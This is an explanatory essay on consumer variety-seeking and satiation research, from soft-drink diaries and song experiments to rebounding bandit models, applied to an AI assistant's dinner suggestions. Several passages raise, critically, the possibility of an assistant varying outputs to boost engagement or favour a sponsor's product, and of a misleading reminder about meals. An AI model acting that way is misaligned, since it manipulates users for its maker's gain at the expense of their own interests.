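# Variety-seeking research and whether AI assistants should vary their outputs on purpose

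## What variety-seeking is and what it would mean for an assistant to vary its outputs

Variety-seeking is switching among options over time, or choosing a mixed set, when one could repeat a favourite. Marketing researchers have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly by watching what people buy and eat. Their findings may also apply to AI assistants, conversational programs that run on language models, which now answer the same everyday questions for the same people repeatedly. For example, if a person asks for a dinner idea every evening, and the assistant's record shows that they liked mushroom risotto most, should it suggest risotto every night?

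Almost nobody would want that. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking*, a paper on how shoppers put together sets of goods, makes the point with tacos: some people look forward to Taco Tuesday all week, and few of them eat tacos at every meal. But it matters a good deal why the person would rather have something else. They may be tired of risotto, in which case it will taste good again after a break. They may just like a change. Mushrooms may have gone up in price, or a friend who hates them may be coming to eat. It is also possible that the person would happily have eaten risotto again, and that the assistant's maker wanted fresh suggestions because these keep people chatting. Deliberate variation, meaning a designer's or a model's choice to make outputs differ from earlier ones, could be right in some of these cases and wrong in others. (Language models also vary by accident, since they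 pick their words partly at random.)

### Wanting a change and having to change

McAlister and Pessemier (1982), in *Variety seeking behavior*, divided varied behaviour into direct and derived. Direct varied behaviour is switching for the sake of variety. Derived varied behaviour is switching for some other reason, such as when the usual brand costs more this week, the shop has run out of it, or one shopper buys for a household whose members like different cereals. At the time, one research tradition treated people's switching as inexplicable, while another tried to explain it. The journal version of the review, *Variety Seeking Behavior* (1982), proposed a model to cover both.

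A thesis on food choice later turned the split into a rule. On each occasion, as van Trijp (1995), in *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, set it out, the consumer compares the value of repeating the last choice with the value of switching. Each option's value has two parts: a lasting one, which comes from the product itself, and a temporary "variety value", which depends on what the person had last time. Write L for the lasting part and V for the variety value. A person who ate dish i yesterday switches to dish j today if

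L(j) + V(j) > L(i) + V(i).

In a made-up example, risotto scores 9 on lasting value and lentil soup scores 7. If the soup has a variety value of 3 tonight and the risotto has none, the person chooses the soup, by 10 to 9. This is true variety-seeking in van Trijp's sense, because without those 3 points the person would have had risotto again. If the person instead switches because a better recipe has raised the soup's lasting value to 10, the behaviour is derived.

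The variety value in this model comes from boredom with the item, satiation with one of its attributes (such as creaminess), and curiosity about something else. Other writers define variety-seeking more loosely. *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption* (Zhang, 2022), a review of 61 articles, describes it as choosing different products when one could keep choosing the favourite, whatever the motive.

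For an assistant, the differences among the motives matter as much as where the line falls. Satiation is a decline in enjoyment with repetition, and it fades after a break. Someone satiated with risotto needs a break from it, or perhaps only from rice, and a good assistant would suggest risotto again in a week or two. Someone with a preference for change per se values the switch itself, and would want something else tonight even if risotto tasted as good as ever and the new dish were no better.

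Van Trijp's main complaint about earlier work was that researchers fitted models to purchase histories, which separated repeating from varying but did not show why people varied. The thesis therefore used a large consumer panel that recorded both brand switches and people's reasons for them. True variety-seeking was more likely for products that buyers cared little about, used for pleasure, and bought with little brand loyalty. If users of assistants resemble these shoppers, they will want more variety in dinner ideas than in tax advice. This is a guess, because the panel did not cover the use of assistants.

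*Towards High Resolution Identification of Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Ho and Ilic, 2014) quotes a strict definition, on which variety-seeking is due to "the utility inherent in variation per se", and then measures it from till data alone. The method, which was checked on more than 350,000 transactions, counts the distinct products a customer buys in a category and compares the count with other customers' counts. Buying three kinds of milk might make someone a variety seeker, while buying three flavours of fruit yoghurt in a year would not if most people buy eight. The comparison within a category is sensible, and the method needs no questionnaire, but it cannot distinguish a person who loves change from a parent buying for three children with different tastes. A log of dinner requests has the same limitation, but an assistant can ask the user why the requests vary.

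### Why people seek variety, and why shops wanted to know

Much of the work on motives comes from Barbara Kahn, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Her curriculum vitae (Kahn, 2016) lists a dissertation on measuring variety-seeking from household purchase records, and joint papers with Rebecca Ratner from 1997, 1999 and 2002. Ratner trained as a social psychologist and teaches marketing at the University of Maryland. Her university profile says she studies why consumers make poor decisions, including variety-seeking.

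Retailers and manufacturers had a financial interest in understanding variety-seeking. *Assortment Variety* (Kahn, Weingarten and Townsend, 2016) cites studies in which shoppers rank variety third among their reasons for choosing a physical store, behind location and price. Variety matters more online, where location hardly counts. But offering it takes more shelf space and stock. Walmart removed thousands of often marginal items from its shelves in 2009, saw its American sales decline, and later put up "It's Back" signs over the products it restored. Among manufacturers, an ice cream maker planning a two-flavour tub needs to know which flavours buyers alternate between, an example given by Quirk's, a trade publication for market researchers.

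*Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services* (Kahn, 1995) proposes a three-part framework for why people seek variety. Zhang summarises the parts as satiation and the need for stimulation, the external situation, and uncertainty about future preferences.

Satiation and the need for stimulation belong together because switching products relieves both. A repeated product gives less and less pleasure and leaves less to notice. A 2019 study by Huang and colleagues, which Zhang describes, suggests that stimulation matters in its own right. Sleepier consumers chose more variety, apparently to keep themselves awake, and purchase data from about 60,000 American households showed the same pattern around the daylight saving time change, which costs people sleep. Menon and Kahn found roughly the reverse among online shoppers, who were less inclined to choose novel products after a more stimulating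 first experience of a website. If this carries over to assistants, which neither study tested, the same person could want a new dish after a dull day and the usual risotto after an exciting one.

The external situation is anything around the choice that pushes people to vary, such as a discount, the layout of a shelf or the form of the offer. Deng and colleagues found in 2016 that people picked a greater variety of sweets and fragrances when the options lay side by side in a row. In four experiments published in 2014, Mittelman and colleagues found that people who built a bundle item by item ended up with more variety than people who chose among ready-made bundles. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* explains part of this by counting the possible choices. Someone who picks four flowers one at a time, each a tulip or a rose, can do so in 16 different orders, and 14 of these give a mixed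 bouquet. A florist who displays finished bouquets needs to show only five, with anywhere from zero to four tulips, and three of the five are mixed. People without a strong preference are more likely to end up with a mixture when more of the possible choices produce one, and they may also take the range on offer as a hint about what is normal. This evidence is also about shoppers, but an assistant that helps someone build a week's menu dish by dish might similarly produce a more varied week than one that shows finished menus, even if the person's tastes were the same.

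When people choose now and consume later, they are uncertain about their future preferences. A shopper on Saturday does not know what they will want to eat on Thursday, so they buy a mixture as a hedge. This reason for variety mostly doesn't apply when someone asks an assistant each evening what to cook that night, but it does apply when they ask on Sunday for the whole week.

Kahn's scheme partly overlaps with McAlister and Pessemier's. A switch caused by a discount belongs under Kahn's external situation, and McAlister and Pessemier would classify it as derived. Because a switch can have such a cause, even a strong habit of switching does not show that a person wants an assistant to supply variety. An assistant that knew about the discount could mention it.

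### What an assistant can vary, and against what

An assistant can describe the same risotto in new words, or give the recipe as a numbered list one night and as a paragraph the next. These are surface variations, which change the wording, order or look but not the content. If it suggests lentil soup instead, or advises the person to eat out, the variation is substantive, because the answer, advice or recommended item has changed. The two carry different risks, since changing the safe cooking temperature it gives for chicken could cause harm that rewording it would not.

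The line between varying the presentation and varying the substance is not always clear, because presentation can affect what people choose. Russo showed in 1977 that when supermarkets listed their unit prices from cheapest to most expensive, shoppers chose differently, although the prices were the same. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999), a paper on software that shops for people, cites this as a warning about online stores, where the seller can rearrange the display at will. An assistant that lists risotto, soup and curry in a different order each night changes only the presentation, but it may still change what the person cooks.

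Surface changes can also alter how much variety people think they are getting. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an assortment's actual variety, the number of distinct items in it, from the variety shoppers perceive. Broniarczyk, Hoyer and McAlister found in 1998 that shoppers overlooked cuts to a range as long as the category filled the same shelf space and their favourite was still there. Huang and Kwong found in 2016 that people thought a menu offered more variety when it was harder to read. Both studies are about shops and menus, but they suggest that an assistant could seem varied while recommending the same four dishes, and that users might not notice if it stopped recommending some dishes.

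An assistant's reply can be compared with its last reply to the same user or with its replies to everyone. If a million people ask for a dinner idea and all of them get risotto, the replies have no variety as a whole, but the suggestion is still a change for anyone who hasn't had risotto lately. If the assistant instead picks a dish at random for each person, the million replies differ widely, but some users will get risotto three nights in a row. *Dynamic Relationships with Customers* (Kahn, 1998) makes a similar distinction about product ranges. A firm can offer many products so that each customer finds exactly the one they want, which Kahn calls a customization strategy, or so that one customer can enjoy different products over time, which Kahn calls a variety-seeking strategy. Someone who asks for a dinner idea every night needs the second kind of variety, and varying replies across users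 won't provide it unless the assistant also keeps track of what it has already suggested to that person.

### Engagement and user benefit

When designers test whether variation works, the easiest thing to measure is engagement, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. Engagement may or may not track user benefit, which is what people gain by standards they would themselves endorse on reflection.

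Suppose an assistant suggests risotto on Monday, and the person types "fine", closes the app and eats at seven. On Tuesday it suggests a Georgian bean stew, then a Thai salad when they hesitate, then something with tamarind. After twenty minutes and fifteen messages, they order a pizza. Tuesday produced far more engagement, but Monday served the person better if they wanted a cheap, pleasant dinner by seven. If they are trying to learn to cook, Tuesday may have been more useful, even though they ordered pizza. The message count is the same whichever goal they had, so it can't be used to tell which evening was better for them.

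An early recommender had a version of this problem. The video rental chain Blockbuster tested an in-store system called Take10, which listed ten films for each customer based on their rental history. According to West and colleagues, the system never collected customers' opinions of the films they had rented and did not account for several family members using one card. Customers did not like it, and Blockbuster withdrew it. A rental shows that someone took a film home but not whether they liked it, and a shared card can make parents who rent thrillers and children who rent cartoons look like one person with very broad tastes. West and colleagues concluded that such systems should ask people afterwards what they thought. An assistant that helped someone choose dinner could likewise ask about it the next morning.

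In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, Kahn said that marketers want people to consume as much of their product as possible, and that boredom gets in the way. Her example was a person who eats vanilla yoghurt for lunch every day. They tire of the vanilla more slowly if they have other flavours in the fridge and expect to eat them later. The eater enjoys lunch for longer and the shop sells more yoghurt, so both benefit unless the eater would have been better off buying less.

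Whether an assistant should vary its outputs on purpose depends on whether users want variety, whether it benefits them, and whose purpose it serves. Shoppers' switching is weak evidence by itself that people want variety, because so much of it has other causes. People's own reports can disagree about whether variety benefits them. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people enjoyed varied sequences less while they were having them but rated them more highly afterwards. Variation can also serve a sponsor, as when an assistant replaces a risotto with a dish made with the sponsor's sauce. West and colleagues mention a similar controversy in the late 1990s over Amazon's decision to put "preferred advertisers" at the top of its recommendation lists, where a customer could easily have mistaken the recommendation of an unfamiliar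 title for disinterested advice.

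## How enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers with time

Satiation is the simplest reason for an assistant to vary its suggestions. Someone who loves risotto might enjoy lentil soup more tonight, depending on how quickly their enjoyment of risotto falls, how quickly it returns, and how long they wait between helpings.

### A stock that fills and drains

*A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) starts from one person's soft drink diary. Most of the switches between drinks were "derived", meaning they had a cause other than a wish for variety, such as a low price, an unavailable brand or needing a mixer for Scotch. The model covers only "direct" switches, such as choosing a 7-Up for a change. It was published in a journal in 1982 and is usually cited with that date.

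McAlister makes three assumptions. First, a drink is a bundle of attributes, such as caffeine and fruit flavour, and drinking it adds to the person's stock of each. Second, the stocks then shrink as the body processes what it has taken in or the person forgets it. Third, each stock has an ideal level, and a drink appeals most when it would bring the stocks close to their ideal levels.

For a single attribute, write I(t) for the stock just before the choice at time t, X(t−1) for the amount in the previous drink, and g for the share of the stock that survives from one occasion to the next. Then

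I(t) = g × [I(t−1) + X(t−1)].

If the person now considers a drink that contains an amount X of the attribute, the attribute contributes

P = −w × [I(t) + X − A]²

to the drink's appeal, where A is the ideal stock and w is the attribute's importance. The drink's total appeal is the sum of P over all its attributes. P is zero when the drink would bring the stock exactly to its ideal, and negative when the stock would end up either too low or too high.

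In McAlister's illustration, a Coke has 9 units of caffeine, a Dr Pepper has 7, and half the caffeine stock disappears overnight. Someone who drinks Coke, Coke and Dr Pepper on three successive days has a stock of 9, then 13.5, then 13.75, which falls to about 6.9 by the fourth day. To finish the example with invented numbers, suppose that only caffeine matters, its ideal stock is 10 and w is 1. Another Coke would raise the stock to 15.9 and score −34.5, while a caffeine-free drink would leave it at 6.9 and score −9.8, so the person chooses the caffeine-free drink. A day later the stock has halved again. Coke now scores −5.9 and the caffeine-free drink −43.1, so the person goes back to Coke. The choices vary even though nothing in the calculation is random and the person doesn't value change itself.

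Jeuland's earlier model kept a separate stock for each brand. McAlister objected that this ignores similarity between brands. In Jeuland's model, a person who has just had Pepsi, Dr Pepper, RC Cola and another Pepsi has no "Coke stock", and neither does a person who has been drinking 7-Up and Sprite, but the first is much less likely to want a Coke. Similarly, an assistant's log might show that a user hasn't had mushroom risotto for a month, but the user might still be tired of mushrooms after a week of mushroom soup and stroganoff.

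McAlister tested the model on 36 business students, who reported what they drank and ranked ten soft drinks over 81 days in late 1978. She fitted the model to the first 50 days and checked it on the last 30. It predicted the students' choices better than two versions that treated each choice as independent of earlier ones. The sample was small and covered only one type of product. McAlister also set g arbitrarily to one half for every student and every attribute. The model's better predictions despite this arbitrary value suggest that recent consumption helps predict choices.

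According to the paper, asking people what they like in general can be misleading. Someone may want a very sweet drink when their stock of sweetness is low and an unsweetened one when it is high. A model built on their average preference would wrongly recommend a moderately sweet drink in both cases. An assistant that stores "likes medium-spicy food" in a user's profile could make the same mistake.

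Inferring satiation from a record of purchases is harder. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* compares McAlister's model with six simple models that treat choice as partly random. The simple models predicted better, even on data simulated from McAlister's model, so satiation can look like random switching in a purchase log. In *Satiation and switching*, Sarigöllü (1998) estimated g from purchases instead of fixing it in advance, and reported that this could separate random switching from satiation. However, Sarigöllü tested the method on simulated data, and an assistant would have to apply it to a few dozen requests from one person.

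### The same idea inside a recommender

Many designers of recommender systems think of their task as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The system repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time, such as the user's rating. In the classical version each arm's average reward stays fixed, so once the system has found the best arm it should choose that arm forever. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, changed this so that an arm's reward falls with use and rebounds with rest. Without random noise, their rule for each item is

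s(t) = g × [s(t−1) + u(t−1)]

reward = b − L × s(t).

Here s is the user's satiation with the item, and u is 1 if the system showed the item last time and 0 otherwise. The base reward b is how much the user likes the item when it is fresh, and L is how strongly satiation cuts the reward. (Liu and colleagues write γ for g and λ for L. This L is unrelated to the lasting value in van Trijp's rule.) Satiation starts at zero and begins to build only after the first showing.

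The first line is McAlister's stock rule with one unit added per helping. But each item has its own stock, as in Jeuland's model, so eating mushroom soup doesn't affect a person's predicted appetite for mushroom risotto. To use the bandit for dinner suggestions, a designer would need to add back the effect of similarity between dishes.

Suppose risotto is the favourite, with b = 10, and lentil soup comes second, with b = 8. Both have g = 0.5 and L = 3. The simplest strategy is the greedy policy, which picks whichever dish would give more pleasure right now.

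| Pick | Risotto would give | Soup would give | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | Risotto |
| 2 | 8.50 | 8.00 | Risotto |
| 3 | 7.75 | 8.00 | Soup |
| 4 | 8.88 | 6.50 | Risotto |
| 5 | 7.94 | 7.25 | Risotto |
| 6 | 7.47 | 7.63 | Soup |

At the second pick, satiation with risotto is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so risotto gives 10 − 3 × 0.5 = 8.5. By the third pick, satiation has risen to 0.75 and soup is narrowly better. One night off brings risotto back up to 8.88. The result is two nights of risotto, one of soup, and then the same again.

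The six greedy dinners total 50.94 points, against 47.91 for risotto every night. The order risotto, soup, risotto, risotto, soup, risotto scores higher, at 51.78, with the same number of helpings of each dish, because the first break comes earlier, before the person has tired of risotto. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal when all items share the same b, g and L and there is no noise, in which case it cycles through the items in order. It is also optimal when g is zero, because then nobody gets satiated. In other cases it can fail, and the system may need to plan several steps ahead. In this example, the greedy rule gains 3.03 points over constant repetition, and planning ahead adds only 0.84 more.

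The harder problem is that an assistant doesn't know anyone's g or L. Liu and colleagues propose a procedure that estimates them by choosing each item repeatedly and observing the rewards before planning. With a music service, this might bore the listener for a few minutes. A dinner assistant would have to serve someone risotto night after night to learn how quickly they tire of it, so in practice it would do better to ask.

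### When gaps let the favourite win

The example so far assumes that the person chooses again at every step. If they instead leave d steps from one helping to the next, and always have the favourite, their satiation at mealtimes rises towards

g^d / (1 − g^d)

and never goes beyond it. With d = 1, the limit is 1, and risotto would eventually give only 7 points, less than fresh soup. With d = 2, meaning one empty step between meals, the limit is one third and risotto never drops below 9. Since soup gives 8 at best, the favourite wins every time. If a step is a day and the person asks for a suggestion once a week, risotto stays above 9.97 indefinitely.

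The required gap depends on g. When g is 0.9, satiation fades slowly, and the favourite would need nine steps between helpings before it always beat the alternatives. A designer therefore can't conclude from the formula alone that a week is long enough between servings of risotto.

Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, directly tested the effect of gaps between repetitions. They suspected that people had tired of repetition in earlier studies, including the song experiments by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, because those studies left no time for recovery. In their first experiment, 106 members of an online panel picked their three favourites from 21 songs and then heard nine plays. Some heard only their top song, while others heard a random mix of all three. Half of the listeners heard the songs back to back, and the rest had a one-minute delay between plays.

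With no delay between plays, listeners who heard the mix enjoyed the session more than those who heard only their favourite, but a one-minute delay reversed the result. The delay mattered because enjoyment of the repeated favourite, rated during the session, fell clearly when the plays ran together but showed no reliable fall when they were a minute apart. It made no meaningful difference whether people spent the minute looking at a loading bar or solving anagrams, so enjoyment seems to have recovered simply because time passed.

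The other two experiments let people choose. In the second, seventy students filled ten slots from a library of nine classical pieces, either all in advance or one at a time, and heard them with or without two-minute breaks. When there were breaks, those who chose in advance picked a wider variety of pieces than those who chose as they went, and liked the result less. This is the diversification bias, the tendency to pick more variety when choosing for several future occasions at once. The bias disappeared when there were no breaks. In the third experiment, 138 usable participants chose beach photographs to view with gaps of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. People who chose one photo at a time wanted less variety as the gap grew. People who chose in advance picked the same amount of variety whatever the gap, as though they had not considered the gap.

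The evidence for this last pattern is weaker than for the songs. The interaction between gap length and way of choosing fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference in variety was clear by itself only at 90 seconds. Average enjoyment of the photographs, on a scale from −4 to +4, also fell from 1.67 with no gap to −0.19 with the longest gap. This was probably because people had to do an unrelated task while they waited, so the drop wouldn't apply to someone who waits a day between dinners.

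The experiments suggest that an assistant should give more weight to how often a person consumes something than to how often it comes up in conversation. A user who asks ten questions about risotto in an hour while planning one meal would be no more tired of eating it. The experiments also suggest taking some care with requests for a whole week's menu, since people who plan ahead may ask for more variety than they will enjoy when the meals are a day apart. But nobody in these experiments used an assistant, and results from songs played a minute apart may not apply well to dinners a day apart.

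Studies of food disagree about how long recovery takes. Galak and colleagues cite work by Zandstra and colleagues in which Dutch participants became considerably satiated with pasta in a curry meat sauce after eating it once a week for ten weeks. *Desire over Time*, Redden's (2015) review of satiation research, cites a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no sign of satiation. The studies used different dishes and lasted different lengths of time, so they don't establish whether people will tire of a favourite dish if they eat it weekly. An assistant could start with a week's gap as a guess and adjust it when the person asks to have a dish more or less often.

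### Getting the enjoyment back without switching

Redden argues that satiation depends partly on people's sense, in the moment, of how much they have already had, and not only on how much they consumed and how long ago. Several findings support this. People with amnesia, who do not remember their last meal, show less satiation. Imagining eating a food can make people enjoy it less afterwards. In one experiment, people who had looked at a beach photo for five minutes rated their exposure on a scale that made it seem high compared with other people's, and then enjoyed the photo less when they saw it again. If Redden is right, there may be remedies for satiation besides waiting or having something else.

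Memory can also help people recover. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found in *Variety Amnesia* that people recovered faster when they recalled the other things they had consumed, but rarely did so unprompted. Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine* describes the three studies. In one, people were keener to see a close friend after thinking about time spent with other friends. In another, participants heard a favourite song 20 times, and three weeks later they enjoyed it more if they recalled other songs they had heard since. The third tested the same idea with jellybeans. Time alone may not be enough, since Redden said the participants in the song study seemed to have recovered little even after three weeks.

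An assistant with a record of someone's dinners could truthfully say, "You've had dal, tacos and a roast since your last risotto," and that reminder might make risotto more attractive again. Whether this would work in a chat is an open question, and the reminder would be dishonest if the assistant had only suggested those meals and didn't know what the person ate.

Even unwelcome interruptions can also restore enjoyment. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its original adverts. The students then compared it with another sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favoured *Taxi*. Those who saw the adverts gave it 0.92, and those who did not gave it −0.90. A separate group, asked to predict the ratings, expected the adverts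 to make the programme worse.

To check whether the adverts merely made the programme look good by comparison, Nelson and colleagues showed everyone the same two adverts with a short documentary about ducks, either before and after it or in the middle. Viewers still rated the interrupted version higher, at 4.13 against 3.54 on a nine-point scale. People who watched without a break liked the second half less than the first, while the interrupted viewers showed no reliable drop.

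Interruptions did not always increase enjoyment. In a study of an animated sword fight, viewers aged 35 and under preferred the interrupted version, and older viewers preferred it whole. In the last study, people tended to tire of one Bollywood dance video, and adverts raised its rating from 3.41 to 5.35. Adverts did not raise the rating of a faster-moving one that held their interest. An interruption apparently helps only when enjoyment is already fading. Interrupting somebody who is following a recipe would be silly, but when an assistant reads a long story aloud, a pause might work as well as a change of story.

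Expecting variety later can also increase enjoyment now, as in Kahn's yoghurt example. Lundquist College's *Jelly Beans, Music, and Consumer Behavior* reports experiments by Sevilla, Zhang and Kahn in which people enjoyed a song or jellybean flavour more when they knew another was coming. This worked only if the later item seemed at least as good as the current one and belonged to the same or a related category. Expecting something unpleasant reduced enjoyment. So an assistant might suggest risotto tonight and mention a Thai curry for Friday, if the person likes Thai curry at least as much.

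The description of an item can have a similar effect. Redden reports that people who ate jellybeans labelled by flavour, such as cherry or lemon, tired of them less quickly than people who ate the same assortment labelled only "jellybean". This may support surface variation, since "saffron risotto with peas" may feel less repetitive than "rice again". But the jellybeans did differ in flavour, and a new name for an identical dish might help once and then annoy the person when they taste it.

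### What happened with human raters

Most of these experiments tested psychological theories without using a recommender. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to that of an assistant. They asked whether people's ratings stay fixed while a system recommends things to them, which is an assumption of classical bandit models.

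The participants, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated every one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family strip, an office strip, a series of one-off gags, and two sets of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. Most people read comics chosen by a bandit algorithm or chose their own. The main test compared two other groups, who read the same 50 comics in different fixed orders. Forty people read the series in rotation, and 38 read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. If preferences were fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating from both groups.

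Rotation raised the average rating by 0.29 points for the family strip, 0.45 for the conservative cartoons and 0.57 for the liberal ones. For the gags and the office strip, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Rotation had opposite effects on frequent and less frequent readers. People who read comics daily gave all five series lower ratings under rotation, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while people who read them less often gave higher ratings, by 0.55 to 1.48 points. For the office strip, a loss of 0.65 among daily readers and a gain of 0.55 among the others almost cancelled out, so a designer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that order made no difference.

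The heavy readers don't fit a simple satiation account, which predicts that they would tire of ten similar comics in a row like everyone else. They may satiate more slowly, or enjoy settling into a series. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may want variety because they are still exploring. *Hybrid consumption paths in the attribute space* (Jiménez-Martín and Ladron-de-Guevara Martinez, 2008) found nearly the reverse in purchases of fabric softener, crackers and ketchup. Shoppers tended to repeat their choices while a product was unfamiliar and to seek variety once they knew it well. Familiarity evidently affects how much variety people want, but the direction of the effect may depend on the product, so an assistant can't safely assume that new users want variety and long-time users want their favourites.

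The comics experiment has several limitations. Each group of heavy or light readers in the main test had only 16 to 23 people. Reading fifty comics in one sitting is unusual, and in the blocked sequence a whole series could fall at the end, when readers were tired of the task itself. The team also chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, whereas people do have strong feelings about dinner. The experiment does show that ratings can depend on what a system has just recommended, even within half an hour, but not how much of that effect is due to satiation.

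In a more exploratory comparison, 63% of people in the blocked group said afterwards that the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 78% in the rotation group. The figure was 81% among people who chose the sequence themselves, although their total ratings were not the highest. For a dinner assistant, offering a choice between risotto and something new may be safer than deciding for the person.

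### What an assistant would need to find out

Satiation could justify a change only if the assistant knew when the person last had something, not just when it last suggested it. People ignore suggestions, eat out and cook without asking anyone. If someone turned down risotto on Monday and Tuesday but accepted it on Wednesday, they could be eating it for the first time that week. The assistant could ask what they have eaten lately.

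It would also need some idea of which things count as similar. Redden's review suggests that people tire of whichever feature they notice most. With many foods this is flavour, and buyers of crisps switch flavours more readily than brands. In a study of bread it was hardness. Someone tired of risotto might be tired of rice, mushrooms or soft food, and if it is soft food, a creamy soup wouldn't help. McAlister pointed out that sweetness from cake and fruit adds to the stock that makes a soft drink less appealing, so the relevant history can extend well beyond the category the person is asking about.

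People also differ in how repetition affects their enjoyment. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (Galak, Kim and Redden, 2022) found that enjoyment stays flat in some people, declines steadily in others, and in others the decline sets in fast. A fixed rule such as "never suggest the same dish twice in a week" would needlessly deprive people whose enjoyment stays flat of a favourite. One person's desire for variety may also change, and *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* allows its strength to vary from one purchase to the next. The person's own history is the best guide available, but what they say at the time should override it.

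All of this concerns things that people consume for enjoyment. If someone asks for the safe cooking temperature for chicken, the answer is useful because it is correct, and it is as correct the tenth time as the first. In the bandit's terms, L is zero, and no second-best temperature becomes attractive after a rest. The person might get tired of a joke attached to the answer, but the assistant could drop or change the joke without changing the temperature. Sometimes a person asks the same question again because the first explanation confused them. They need a clearer explanation, which would also have been better the first time.

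## Why people choose variety they enjoy less

Researchers have repeatedly seen people choose things they enjoy less than a favourite, but it is much less certain that a taste for change is the reason. Switching from risotto to lentil soup makes sense if the risotto has grown dull. It is harder to explain if the risotto would still have tasted better, though the person may value the switch itself. If many people do, an assistant would have a reason to vary its suggestions even for users who never tire of anything.

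### A taste for change, or for stimulation

The idea grew out of the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity in the 1950s and 1960s. Berlyne held that new, complex or surprising things arouse people, and that people like a moderate amount of arousal best, a view known as optimal stimulation theory. With too little arousal they get bored and look for something new, and with too much they go back to what they know. Berlyne also distinguished exploring for useful information from exploring for its own sake. Someone who tastes six olive oils to decide which to buy is looking for information, while someone who tastes them out of boredom, with no plan to buy, is exploring for its own sake.

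Researchers can test whether optimal stimulation or satiation better explains why people switch. In McAlister's model, people have had too much of particular attributes, whereas in Berlyne's theory they lack stimulation in general. That stimulation can come from any source, so a bored diner could try the soup or eat risotto again while watching a good film. If an exciting film makes people more willing to repeat a dish, that points to stimulation. Menon and Kahn found that a stimulating website made shoppers less inclined towards novel products, which fits this pattern.

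Gullo (2019) found that people's variety-seeking changed over the day, and that changes in body temperature, a measure of arousal, helped to explain the pattern. Sunlight and whether someone was a morning or an evening person also altered the effect. Satiation alone would not predict this, because sunlight does not make a yoghurt flavour more tiresome. But the result doesn't establish that people value change itself, because arousal could also affect how curious they are about particular products. An assistant's user might want more novelty at one time of day than another, although the study examined only consumers' choices.

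The preference for variety is also hard to measure. Van Trijp complained that researchers had proposed several measures of varied consumption but largely ignored whether the measures were valid. Laboratory experiments leave out many of the influences that compete with a desire for variety when people choose what to eat at home.

A more direct test is to have people rate each option as they consume it. Satiation gives them a reason to switch once they would enjoy the alternative more than the favourite. If they switch while they would still enjoy the favourite more, they have some other reason. It could be a preference for change for its own sake, curiosity, a wish for a better memory of the experience, or a wrong guess about how much they would enjoy the favourite. The test can therefore rule out satiation, but it can't show which of these other reasons applies.

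### Songs that people liked less

Ratner and colleagues applied this test to music. In their first experiment, as Galak and colleagues describe it, participants heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and rated their enjoyment along the way. They enjoyed it at first, but decidedly less after the sixth play. So a listener who switches away from a favourite song after one or two plays probably isn't doing so because they have tired of it.

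Ratner and colleagues looked for evidence that hearing a weaker song makes a favourite sound better when it returns, and found none. Such a contrast effect could justify switching early, because the listener would gain back later the enjoyment they gave up. People still seem to believe in the effect. Ratner, Novemsky and Kahneman reported at a 1998 conference that contrast effects appeared in consumers' predictions but not in their enjoyment at the time.

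IESE, a Spanish business school, draws the opposite lesson from research on restaurants, that alternating lower and higher experiences can give repeated boosts. It advises museum visitors to see some lesser-known landscapes between Rembrandt and Vermeer. Both findings could be right. A diner may compare a restaurant with expectations that the last one raised, while someone rating a familiar song may already know how good it is. But the song experiments don't support having an assistant recommend a mediocre dinner to make the next one better.

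Ratner and colleagues found a conflict between enjoyment and memory when they compared sequences of songs the listener liked a lot with sequences that mixed in songs they liked less. Three studies suggest that people looked back more fondly on the mixed sequences. This could sustain a habit of switching, since someone who remembers the varied session as the better one will probably choose variety again and have no reason to think they enjoyed it less.

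In the fifth experiment, 59 people rated 12 popular songs on a 100-point scale and then made 20 choices of what to hear. For ten of the choices they had three songs to pick from, such as their first, third and sixth favourites. For the other ten they had six, such as their second, fourth and seventh favourites plus the three they liked least. They rated each song again after hearing it. The researchers expected that nobody would pick the disliked songs and wanted to see whether having them as options changed how much people enjoyed the good ones.

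| Song's rank within the set | Three songds: share of choices | Three songs: average rating | Six songs: share of choices | Six songs: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 81 | 35.3% | 82 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 64 | 25.8% | 68 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 39 | 16.0% | 42 |
| 4 | – | – | 8.7% | 29 |
| 5 | – | – | 7.5% | 19 |
| 6 | – | – | 6.7% | 19 |

People chose disliked songs almost a quarter of the time from the six-song set, and 38 of the 59 participants chose the worst song available at least once. Weighting each song's rating by how often people chose it gives an average enjoyment of about 67 with three songs and 59 with six. The best song was rated about the same in both sets, so average enjoyment fell because of what people chose.

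Satiation doesn't explain these choices well. Ratner and colleagues reported that participants did not become satiated with their top-ranked songs. In the three-song set, participants played the best song about five times out of ten on average, fewer than it took for enjoyment to drop in the first experiment. They still gave a fifth of their plays to a song that scored 39 when one that scored 81 was available.

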